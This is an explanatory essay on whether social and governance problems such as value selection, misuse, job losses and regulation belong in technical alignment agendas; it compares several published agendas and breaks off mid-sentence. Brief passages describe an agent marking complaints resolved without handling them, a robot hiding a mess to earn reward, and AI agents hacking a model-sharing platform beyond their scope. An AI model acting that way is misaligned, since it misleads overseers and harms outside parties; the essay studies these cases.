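# Whether sociotechnical and governance problems belong inside technical alignment agendas

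## What the dispute is about

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Researchers in the field publish lists of open problems for others to work on, called technical alignment agendas. For example, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) poses more than 200 research questions. Some agendas include only problems about the models themselves, such as how to find out what a model has learned or how to train it not to cheat. Others also cover whose values a system should follow, what criminals could do with it, what happens to people's jobs, and who should regulate it. People in the field disagree about whether these social and political problems belong in a technical alignment agenda.

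### The terms

Intent alignment is the narrowest of the terms. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system as aligned when it is trying to do what a given person or organisation wants it to do. An aligned system can therefore still make mistakes, and what its operator wants may be bad. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, is in charge of refunds. If it pays the wrong customer because two account numbers look alike, it has made a mistake but is still aligned with its operator. If it marks complaints as resolved without dealing with them, because its training rewarded resolved complaints, it isn't aligned, however skilled it may be.

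AI safety is a wider and less settled term. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broadest use, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including a study of racial bias in a hiring program. They also document that safety researchers and organisations tend to keep the term for catastrophes that future systems might cause, such as a terrorist attack planned with a model's help. Official usage has also changed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they count effects on the labour market as systemic. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition keeps labour-market effects but leaves those four topics to other bodies and concentrates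 on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

A sociotechnical problem arises from the interaction of a technical system with people and institutions, so changing the system alone cannot solve it. As a working test, Anwar and colleagues ask whether a problem mainly needs expertise from outside AI and requires looking at the model together with the society around it. Safety engineers knew long before modern AI that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this lesson to machine learning. One of its examples is a model for allocating care to high-risk patients in the United States. The developers used what each patient's care had cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients there spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their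 needs, even though the developers were explicitly worried about bias. An engineer can and should choose a better stand-in than cost, but that would not fix the inequality that produced the figures or whatever in the organisation allowed the original choice.

Governance covers the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. One example is a company's safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most risk management was still voluntary then, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

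### An agent that does what it is told

Suppose a telephone company replaces the first line of its call centre with an AI agent that is meant to answer routine questions, settle billing complaints cheaply and talk customers out of leaving. The agent does all of this exactly as the company wants and makes few errors. Its intent alignment with the company needs no further work, but there are still at least four things to argue about.

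A customer who is paying for a service she no longer uses calls her telephone company about her bill and reaches an AI agent. The company would rather she kept paying, and she would rather know. Whether the agent should tell her is a problem of value selection, which means deciding which values, and whose, an AI system should follow. Making the agent more obedient won't solve this problem, because someone still has to decide whom it should obey. The developer that trained the underlying model may also forbid certain sales tactics, whatever the telephone company prefers. Anwar and colleagues define the relevant intent as the developer's, which makes the research problem cleaner but doesn't help the customer. Krueger (2026), in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, worries that in practice nobody will choose the values. He argues that competitive pressure may determine which values AI systems follow,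 and that the systems may end up aligned with companies that care about profit and not, fundamentally, about people.

The dispute also covers misuse. A good call centre agent is patient, persuasive and able to get strangers to confirm their personal details, and a fraudster would want the same abilities. Capabilities that can serve both harmless and harmful ends are called dual-use. Intent alignment doesn't by itself prevent their misuse, because an agent aligned with its operator tries to do what the operator wants, even if the operator is a fraudster. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make the same point in *Misalignment or misuse?* about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future, much more powerful AI agents with general intelligence. They accept that a misaligned AGI would pose catastrophic risks, but they think an aligned one would also create a substantial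 risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. They don't think alignment and preventing misuse must conflict, since in principle some approaches to alignment would leave the risk of misuse unchanged.

The third problem is the effect on work, and the telephone company example resembles real cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia shed hundreds of workers from its chat support line as it brought AI in, and that Microsoft cut its customer service workforce from about 50,000 to 40,000 over several years, partly through automation. Both figures come from unnamed people who know the operations. Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports a Gartner survey in which only 21% of 275 service leaders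 said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI. Those organisations cut 16.7% of the workforce on average, which is roughly 3.5% across the whole sample, ignoring differences in size and any hiring elsewhere. Some large employers seem to be cutting deeply, while most have not yet cut at all.

Whatever the right number is, these jobs are lost because the AI agent does what its buyer wants, which is to cut the wage bill. Salespeople at several technology companies told the reporters that they routinely pitch call centre AI as a way to lower labour costs. The workers who lose their jobs tend to have little to fall back on. In TechTarget's *World leaders confront AI layoffs; more in store for contact centers*, Forrester analyst Kate Leggett expects the jobs to go first in industries such as retail and food services, where staff answer simple questions for "barely a living wage".

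Now suppose the staff or the customers object. The problem of governance is who may stop the agent. The managers can switch it off, but it is doing what they want. The developer could withdraw the model if its terms of use allow that. A regulator could step in if it has the power, and TechTarget reported in mid-2026 that several national, state and city governments were considering ways to slow the replacement of workers by AI. But governance is harder than finding someone who can switch the agent off. Many of the people who lost work at Commonwealth Bank were contractors at a call centre outside Johannesburg, and the bank pointed out that it had added more than 140 roles at its Australian call centres over the previous six months. A bank that did this could fully comply with an Australian rule against cutting Australian jobs without helping the workers in South Africa.

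### Classification, priority and responsibility

Much of the argument over these four problems arises because people are answering different questions. Some are asking whether a problem is an alignment problem (classification), and others whether alignment researchers should spend time on it (priority). A separate question is who should decide and who should answer for the result (responsibility).

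A person can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. A researcher may deny that the lost jobs are an alignment problem, since the agent did what its operator wanted, and still think that alignment researchers should spend time on the issue, because those researchers know better than most economists what the next models will be able to do. Another may hold that value selection is part of alignment, because one can't aim a system without picking a target, and yet put it off for years because nobody knows how to make a very capable system hold to any target. A third may devote a career to methods for finding out what values millions of people hold and still insist that an elected body should make the final choice.

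Published agendas contain such combinations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse, where a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, from misalignment, where the system itself knowingly causes harm against that intent. On these definitions the fraudster with the call centre agent presents a misuse problem, not an alignment problem, but the agenda still includes extensive work on misuse.

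Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope. These are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm. They exclude these risks because they often require new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. Yet they describe technical solutions as "only half of the picture" and want effective governance to complement them. They also say some of their technical work should help with structural risks, since a developer that can align a model to any target can align it to one that a regulator sets.

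Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline affect what its researchers read, who works with whom, and who advises politicians as an expert. When an alignment researcher says that job losses are "not alignment", she may only be trying to use the word precisely, but a labour economist who hears her may reasonably conclude that his own work is about to lose its place in the discussion. Listing governance as a problem for machine learning researchers can cause the opposite confusion by suggesting that they should be the ones to settle it, which whoever drew up the list may not have meant.

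### The two communities and the three views

Two research communities approach these problems differently. The AI safety community goes back to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine far more intelligent than people might threaten human survival. Its research is now largely technical and concerns how to make models robust, how to understand what happens inside them, and how to supervise systems that are better at a task than their supervisors.

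The AI ethics community centres on fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social effects of AI, and it draws on social science and philosophy as much as on engineering. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) find that the community's papers cover topics such as algorithmic bias, facial recognition and the lack of recourse for people harmed by automated decisions.

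The communities overlap more in subject than in membership. Both worry about weak governance, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that ethics researchers mainly want governance to establish who is liable and accountable, while safety researchers are more concerned with keeping systems technically reliable. The communities also differ over the word "alignment". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) contrasts alignment as a problem of control with alignment as a problem of justice. In the telephone company example, a safety researcher would probably want to know whether the agent would still follow instructions if it were far more capable, while an ethics researcher would be more likely to start with who wrote the instructions and who is made worse off by them.

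There are three main positions on what an alignment agenda should contain, and they don't correspond neatly to the two communities. The inclusion view is that sociotechnical and governance problems belong in technical alignment agendas. The narrow view is that an agenda should contain only the technical problem of intent alignment. The division view is that these problems need separate fields or bodies, each answerable for its own part. The first two views directly contradict each other about what an agenda should include. The division view is mainly about responsibility, so a person can hold it and still agree with much of either of the others.

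## Where published agendas draw the line

The agenda of Anwar and colleagues covers all four of the telephone company's problems: value selection, dual use, work and governance. It identifies 18 challenges, in three categories, to assuring that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents, are aligned and safe. Seven concern the scientific understanding of the models, such as why an LLM can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Six concern methods of development and deployment, such as how to stop users from using prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The other five, which are sociotechnical, are the four problems above and what Anwar and colleagues call untrustworthiness, meaning accidental harm to the people who use the system.

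Every challenge comes with research questions, each roughly the size of a dissertation. The agenda is mainly for machine learning researchers, especially junior ones looking for a topic. The five sociotechnical challenges account for 83 of the 214 questions (39%), and 34 of them are about governance. The count is a crude measure of emphasis, since answering some questions would take a new algorithm and answering others would take a theory of corporate power. Still, many of the questions have little to do with training models.

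### What makes a challenge sociotechnical

Anwar and colleagues concede at the outset that LLMs are thoroughly sociotechnical, since people train them on human data and use them in ways that affect others. They use two criteria meant to pick out a smaller group of challenges: the expertise needed comes mainly from outside AI, and the model has to be viewed as entangled with society. Some of the challenges they include don't fit these criteria well. Two of the questions on dual use, for example, are about improving watermarks, hidden patterns that mark a text as machine-written, which is work for computer scientists. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a large proportion of their sociotechnical challenges are also technical.

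They also contrast the two kinds of work by focus, method and evaluation. Suppose a company uses an LLM to screen job applications. A technical study would focus on the model and what it can do. It would probably use a benchmark, such as thousands of paired applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and its evaluation would be a number, such as the gap in acceptance rates. A sociotechnical study would focus on how the screening affects hiring. It might use the same benchmark, but it would also draw on employment law and on interviews with recruiters and rejected applicants, who might help decide what to study. Its evaluation would include whether the practice is lawful and whether people accept it. It would also consider who is evaluating, because a recruiter and a rejected applicant may see the same system differently.

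This describes two research cultures fairly well, but the three contrasts don't always go together. A labour economist who estimates the effect of LLMs on wages is studying a social question with quantitative methods. A computer scientist who watches people use a chatbot and interviews them afterwards may be trying to fix the model.

Anwar and colleagues give several reasons for including sociotechnical and governance problems in an alignment agenda. One is that the sociotechnical challenges would remain even if researchers solved all the technical ones, but this is also true of many problems that nobody would put on an alignment agenda. Another is that researchers might otherwise overlook these problems as "messy or out-of-scope", which is an argument about priority. Anwar and colleagues also argue that technical work which ignores its social setting may produce solutions that are unrealistic,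 irrelevant or even harmful. This bears more directly on what an agenda should contain, because it implies that leaving out the social problems makes the technical work worse.

### The five challenges

Anwar and colleagues begin their discussion of values with the common industry formula that a model should be helpful, harmless and honest. They find little foundational work on why these values should take priority over others, such as respect for human rights, and they point out that the values can conflict, since helping a person may expose that person to some risk. Communities also disagree with each other, and people change their minds as they get older. If nobody deals with these conflicts, a small group of developers may end up imposing its values on everyone else. Anwar and colleagues raise a philosophical question about what justifies choosing one set of values, and technical questions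 about values that are hard to encode and how to test which values a model has. They also ask whether "value alignment" is the right framing, because the phrase may suggest that a technological solution exists when it doesn't.

The dual-use challenge covers misinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, warfare, and biological and chemical weapons, as well as misuse in fields such as health and education. Anwar and colleagues want researchers to work out how much an LLM adds to what a criminal could already do, and to find ways of tracing a harmful text back to the model or user that produced it. They also ask how to turn the apparent consensus among machine learning researchers against weaponising AI into pressure for laws against autonomous weapons, a question closer to planning a campaign than to research.

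Anwar and colleagues count untrustworthiness as a sociotechnical problem, although it includes technical flaws such as biased outputs, uneven performance and leaks of private information. Their reason is that these flaws may take a long time to fix, if anyone can fix them. One of their examples is an American lawyer who cited a court case that ChatGPT had made up. A more accurate model would have helped, and so would knowing that chatbots invent cases. They therefore ask how well users can judge the reliability of an answer, whether users' judgment improves with practice, and how to keep users from ignoring disclaimers.

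The challenge on socioeconomic impact covers effects that reach people through the economy rather than through their own use of a model. Automation may lower the demand for a kind of labour, and wages may then fall even for workers whose employers never buy an AI system. Anwar and colleagues distinguish systems that complement workers from systems that replace them. One of their examples is a call centre where an LLM advises the human agents on handling calls. They warn that such a system may replace the agents once the model is good enough. They ask how to forecast the disruption, how to help displaced workers move to other sectors, and how to design systems that augment workers. A machine learning researcher could start on the design question but would need an economist for most of the others.

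Governance gets the longest treatment. Anwar and colleagues describe some obstacles that would hamper any attempt to govern LLMs: regulators are slow, companies race each other, large corporations lobby, and it is unclear who is liable when a model causes harm. Other obstacles concern particular instruments, such as rules about how developers may train models or controls on computing power, for which few concrete proposals existed in 2024. Anwar and colleagues include governance because it can require developers to use technical safeguards, and can substitute for safeguards that don't exist yet by preventing unsafe development. Some of the questions need technical answers, such as how an outsider could verify that a developer trained a model only on the data it claims to have used. Others are uncomfortable for the intended readers, such as how corporate power influences academic research.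 Anwar and colleagues note that the large majority of AI researchers have taken funding from big technology companies.

Thirteen of the 18 challenges in "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" are fully technical, and its selection of social problems leans towards those that research might help to solve. The paper puts the social problems in a separate chapter to make a long document easier to navigate, and acknowledges that this oversimplifies how closely the technical and social problems are connected. Although the agenda includes social problems, it does not cover all technical work. It leaves out agent foundations (the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act), AI systems whose safety one could prove mathematically, and challenges considered speculative.

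### Alignment "and safety"

Anwar and colleagues define alignment as trying to do what the developer intends, which is in tension with other parts of their agenda. The definition settles whose values a model should follow before the research begins. It also means that job losses are not a failure of alignment if the developer meant the model to do the work. Anwar and colleagues recognize this, and open the chapter on values by saying that they are dropping the assumption about the developer's intent. They also warn early on that alignment could make a system more dangerous if its developer wants to do harm.

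The paper's title seems to leave room for these challenges, since it covers "safety" as well as alignment. Anwar and colleagues consider a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, and they take into account how people deploy and use it. Untrustworthiness clearly fits this definition. The effects on work mostly fit, because nobody plans a fall in wages across a whole occupation, even though the telephone company plans its own layoffs. The definition has no criteria for harm, so it leaves open whether such a fall counts as one. The values challenge fits when developers impose their values without noticing, and fits less well when they do it on purpose.

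Dual use does not fit Anwar and colleagues' definition of safety, which they say leaves out intentional harm. They later say that their discussion of dual use is primarily about intentional misuse. Some misuse could still count as an alignment failure. If a developer forbids fraud and the model helps a fraudster anyway, the model has not behaved as its developer intended. But this reasoning doesn't cover a government that builds its own model to censor its citizens, and censorship is one of the misuses they list.

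Governance, which is neither a harm nor a property of a system, belongs in the agenda because of another word in the title, "assuring". Anwar and colleagues use "assurance" to mean any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, and they count a developer's adherence to responsible practices as such evidence. Outsiders will struggle to get that kind of evidence unless somebody can make companies disclose what they do or let auditors in.

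The words "and safety" therefore resolve much of the tension, but not all of it. Letting safety cover intentional harm, as many other writers do, would easily resolve the rest. How people use this agenda as evidence matters more. It supports the claim that alignment researchers should spend time on social problems, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that these are alignment problems, because most of them fall outside its own definition of alignment.

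### Agendas before 2025

The broad agenda predates Anwar and colleagues' work. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) included labour market forecasts, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars alongside computer science problems such as verifying that a system meets its specification. At the time, many researchers saw these as parts of a single project to make AI good for society.

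*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known agenda of the following years, was much narrower. It deals with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess because its reward depends on not seeing one. The paper mentions privacy, fairness, abuse and policy, but only as related problems that others were working on. This was a decision about the scope of one paper. The narrow scope also made the problems look like ordinary machine learning, which probably helped recruit people who had no interest in debates about the future of humanity.

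OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try, within four years, to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said that other work at the company dealt with misuse, economic disruption and bias, and that it was consulting experts from other disciplines on related sociotechnical problems. This is a simple form of the division view, with the work divided inside one company. Its weakness is that the company can undo the arrangement, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

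### Agendas since 2025

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists open problems that members of the company's alignment team considered important. The team works on catastrophic risks such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control, and it wrote the list for researchers who want to know what technical work would be useful to AI developers. Most entries concern how to evaluate, understand, monitor and supervise models. To address misuse, the team also wants tests that measure how much real harm people can do after bypassing a model's safeguards, and methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking. The list has no separate headings for the choice of values, public regulation or effects on work. This is weak evidence of where the team draws the line, because it calls the list a "tasting menu" and says that it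 is not comprehensive.

The agenda does use the word "governance", but in an unusual sense. Its section "Learned governance for multi-agent alignment" points out that a group of AI agents can fail through poor coordination even if every agent is aligned. It suggests rules or incentives for the agents and compares the problem with human society, where good governance relieves similar failures. Google DeepMind's agenda leaves out structural risks, which arise in much the same way when companies and people are among the parties. It would be odd to count coordination failures as an alignment problem when all the parties are AI agents but not when some are companies. The better explanation for the difference is practical, since a developer can write rules for its own agents but not for its competitors.

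*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries and draws on earlier agendas, including those of Anwar and colleagues and Anthropic. It covers only technical research and explicitly excludes AI policy research, though the contributors stress that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. It still includes all four of the telephone company's problems in some form.

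The contributors introduce value selection through an old engineering distinction between verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking whether the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. The telephone company's agent would pass verification because it does exactly what the company specified. Whether it should tell the customer that she is paying for a service she doesn't use is a question for validation. The contributors call disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but think researchers can work on acceptable ways of managing it. They mention voting and social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

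Dual use appears as a difficulty in drawing the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, because the same laboratory protocol can serve a harmless experiment or a dangerous one. Labour and inequality appear as subjects for field studies that measure AI's effects on them. Governance appears as a set of tools, which could include mechanisms built into chips to help verify compliance with an international agreement, and logs of AI agents' actions that investigators could use to look into accidents. A regulator could use all of these, but what the regulator should require is left to others.

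*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed a second meeting in May 2026. It also excludes policy research, but societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse and accidents, has grown from a short subsection in the 2025 version to one of four main parts. The contributors expanded it because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

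Dual use has become far more urgent since 2024, when Anwar and colleagues could cite studies that found LLMs no more helpful than an internet search to someone trying to make a biological weapon. By 2026 models had surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of relevant laboratory knowledge, and several developers reported that they could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Models that anyone can download and modify were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A developer cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model, and users can remove its safeguards, so some of the defence has to happen elsewhere, for example at the companies that make DNA to order.

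The 2026 edition also has a section on institutions for AI agents. The contributors want researchers to design markets that agents can take part in, reputation and contract systems for agents, and bodies that would advise on which AI behaviour is acceptable. Designing such a body is hard to distinguish from policy research. The boundary between technical and policy work may have become difficult to maintain now that agents act in the economy and deal with strangers.

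The table compares the eight agendas. "Tools only" means that an agenda includes technical tools for governance but not research on what the rules should be.

| Agenda | Values | Dual use | Work | Governance | Stated reason for exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) | Included | In part, through weapons and security | Included | Included | None needed for these four |
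| Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | The subject is accidents; others work on related problems |
| OpenAI's Superalignment announcement (2023) | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Other work at OpenAI covers misuse and economic disruption; outside experts advise on sociotechnical problems |
| Anwar and colleagues (2024) | Included | Included | Included | Included | None needed for these four |
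| Anthropic (2025) | No heading | Included | No heading | Only among AI agents | The aim is to prevent catastrophes; the list is not comprehensive |
| Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) | Developer's intent taken as given | Included | Left out where the harm is structural | Left out, but wanted as a complement | Structural risks often need new norms or institutions and are harder for a developer to address |
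| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Included, as validation | Included | Measurement only | Tools only | Limited to technical research; the scope statement gives no further reason |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Included, as validation | Included | Mainly measurement | Tools, and institutions for AI agents | Limited to technical research; the scope statement gives no further reason |

### What the exclusions have in common

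Dual use is now the least controversial of the four problems. Every agenda in the table from 2024 onwards includes it, whatever its definition of alignment. Developers have reason to address it because the public will blame them for what criminals do with their models, and they can do so by training models to refuse or by monitoring how customers use them.

For the other problems, recent agendas tend to include some tasks within a topic and leave out others, rather than accept or reject whole topics. The Singapore Consensus includes measuring AI's effects on jobs, developing a method for combining people's values, and building a chip that could reveal treaty violations. It mostly leaves out who should compensate the workers, whose values should count, and what the treaty should require. Anwar and colleagues repeatedly include questions of this second kind, such as how to help displaced workers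 and whether governments should slow AI down.

Most of the reasons these agendas give for excluding problems are specific to the organization that wrote them. A developer's limited reach is a sensible reason for Google DeepMind to leave out structural risks, but it has little bearing on what a university researcher or a government institute should work on. Anthropic's team has a remit to prevent catastrophes, and its list reflects that. Neither reason implies that the missing problems are unimportant or that alignment researchers elsewhere should ignore them.

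The Singapore documents exclude policy, which is harder to explain because their contributors come from companies, universities, governments and civil society, and could together have covered it. A likely reason is that leaving policy out made it possible to agree broadly on everything else. The contributors were looking for research on which rival companies and countries could cooperate, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about safety, and Chinese and American participants would find it easier to agree on how to test a model than on how to regulate one.

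Leaving governance problems out of a technical agenda may be a serious limitation. In the conclusion to the 2026 edition, the contributors write that scientific progress may not even be the main bottleneck to managing the risks of AI. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone did not get companies to act. In such cases, companies lacked a reason to use the methods they already had, and an agenda limited to technical research can do little to give them one.

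## The case for including social and governance problems

Arguments for including social and governance problems in technical alignment agendas support different conclusions. Some show that these problems are serious, which hardly anyone in the dispute denies. Others try to show that alignment researchers will do their own work badly, or misunderstand what they are working on, if they leave these problems to somebody else.

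### What alignment would leave unsolved

The simplest argument, which Anwar and colleagues also make, is that perfectly aligned systems could still seriously harm society, so people who want AI to go well should not stop at alignment. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) defends in detail the premise that aligned systems could do such harm, by granting that a system meets an agreed specification and then examining what happens when people use it.

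One example is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to suggest where the police should patrol. When more officers patrol a district, they observe more crime there, and the software uses the new records to suggest sending even more officers. This loop can escalate even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Another example is a small hacking group that would normally give up when faced with unfamiliar software. A model that explains how the software is built, interprets its logs and adapts existing code may make the break-in much more likely to succeed without doing anything its developer forbids.

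Großmann also describes experiments with groups of AI agents. In one of them, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria, although both used models trained on the same written principles. Großmann concedes that none of these experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they are weaker evidence than the argument needs.

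O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that developing advanced AI in an economy built around growth worsens social, environmental and existential risks. They propose remedies such as caps on resource use. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger argues that companies have too little incentive to pay for safety because it is expensive and a common good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for designing AI systems together with the incentives and institutions that govern them.

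It is hard to deny that some problems would remain even if alignment were solved. In response to the objection that alignment was only meant to prevent catastrophes, Großmann argues that this assumes people can identify the catastrophic risks in advance. But a problem that remains after alignment doesn't necessarily belong on an alignment agenda. Großmann wants political and institutional measures alongside technical alignment, not a longer alignment agenda, and machine learning researchers have no special skill in designing resource caps. The case for inclusion must also show either that nobody else will do the work or that alignment researchers need it for their own research.

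### Two car crashes

The best evidence that alignment researchers need to include social and governance problems comes from accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared categories from the 2016 agenda of Amodei and colleagues with real failures. They argue that a list of safety problems should help people understand how systems fail, and that a purely technical list doesn't do this well enough.

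In March 2018 a self-driving Uber on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Technical safety terms describe much of what went wrong. Uber was collecting data on public roads to improve its software, which created the risk of doing harm while learning, a problem Amodei and colleagues call "safe exploration". The software failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, who was there to take over, was looking at a phone, which safety researchers call "absent supervision".

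But Uber had a safeguard against inattentive operators, since managers could review their behavior and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that managers rarely did, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". A researcher who knew only the technical vocabulary might have recommended a monitoring system that Uber already had.

The other crash happened in May 2016 near Williston, Florida, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky and drove into it. The relevant technical idea is "safe interruptibility", meaning that a person can stop the system. The driver could have stopped the car, but he had come to rely on it and was not ready to act. The NTSB named overreliance on automation among the causes, and found that monitoring the driver through his use of the steering wheel did not keep him engaged.

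The two crashes support the inclusion view to different degrees. Tesla's problem could be fixed technically, with a better way to keep drivers attentive, and researchers had already done plenty of work on how people behave around autopilots. Engineers have to consider whether a person will stop the system as well as whether they can. Uber's problem is harder to fit into a narrow agenda. Better perception software might have saved the woman's life, but no software change would have made the managers use the monitoring they had.

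Raji and Dobbe chose each case to fit a category, so their examples show that such failures happen, but not how common they are. The crashes are a good reason to study the operators, managers and bystanders around a system, but no reason to add wages or treaties to an alignment agenda.

Later work has extended the argument to language models. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters normally judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, but the paper points to a variant in which they first see how the interaction would turn out. This change to a technical method comes from thinking about what happens to the user afterwards. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) focuses more on institutions. It proposes that a safety review should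 assess whether an AI system makes an organisation better or worse at catching its own errors, which at Uber would have required looking at the managers.

### Who uses the results

Another argument is that no technical advance is safe in itself. Methods that make AI systems obedient or easier to understand are useful to anyone who has them, whatever that person's aims. Researchers therefore can't know whether their work will help without some idea of who will use it and for what. An obedient coding assistant is just as useful to a team that is building something reckless. A tool for looking inside a model may reveal that the model has learned a dangerous goal, but it may also help the developer build the next model faster.

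Casper (2025), in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, also argues that alignment could be enough for safety only if no catastrophe came from the combined effects of many systems and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which already does what its users want, whether that is producing electricity or destroying cities. The continuing danger of nuclear war comes from institutions, not technical faults. He adds that progress on alignment may bring powerful systems sooner and make their misuse more harmful.

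A technical alignment researcher objected in the comments that people sometimes ignoring good safety practices is no reason to stop inventing them. If laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate containment, the researcher argued, one group of people should develop better containment, another should persuade laboratories to use it, and a third should argue against the riskiest experiments. This is a fair reply to the claim that technical work is pointless. It is a weaker reply to the claim that technical work can backfire, because a method for making AI obey has many harmful uses, while better containment has few.

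Casper answered that he was not against alignment solutions, but thought it more likely than not that the field was already good enough at alignment for safety. That view looks less plausible since 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the hack a misalignment incident. Großmann quotes an agent that noted the attack was outside its intended scope but carried on because its peers were doing it.

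The argument from use doesn't depend on Casper's optimism, however. Its limit is that researchers can sometimes make the social judgment quickly. Someone who believes that uncontrollable AI is by far the greatest danger can reasonably conclude that better control helps on balance, without forecasting what every user will do. That person has still made a judgment about society and should be able to defend it, but this is a much smaller demand than adding governance to a list of research problems.

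### Who has a say

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, made the best-known case for a sociotechnical approach in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023). They wrote it when large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of current or future advanced AI. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises those questions as how to hold companies accountable and how to govern a technology that could transform society.

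Nelson developed the idea in a lecture at Oxford. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, she contrasted the technical work of encoding values in a system with "thick alignment", which also examines the incentives, power and social setting around the system. The overview connects this to the principle in liberal political philosophy that people who exercise power over others must be able to justify it to them in terms everyone could reasonably accept.

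Whoever decides how a widely used AI system behaves has power over the people it affects and so, by that principle, owes them a justification. Technical success does not provide one. If the telephone company's agent doesn't tell a customer that she is paying for a service she doesn't use, the company can't justify that silence by showing her that the agent follows instructions very accurately. On this view, alignment is therefore unfinished until somebody works out who should decide and how the people affected can object.

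Raji and Dobbe describe how the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's film recommendations, exposed subscribers' private records, leading some of them to sue. American law protects video records unusually well, which gave the subscribers some leverage. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that law, given how much it gained from better recommendations. Subscribers bore the risk to their privacy, but other people had weighed that risk against the benefits.

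This argument goes further than the observation that some problems would outlast alignment, because it identifies something that technical success leaves out. It also creates a difficulty for the inclusion view, because if legitimacy is missing, it isn't obvious that alignment researchers should supply it, since nobody elected them either. They can study ways of consulting the public and leave the decisions to people with the authority to make them. Nelson's own example of good practice, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, came from a government process rather than a research programme. Her team at the White House drafted it after a year of consultation.

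### Aligned for whom

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026), probably the strongest recent statement of the inclusion view, avoids this difficulty by making "for whom?" part of what alignment means. LaCroix borrows a framework from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee. Problems can arise because the two want different things or because the principal can't see what the agent is doing.

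Applied to AI, the framework gives three sources of misalignment, which LaCroix calls axes:

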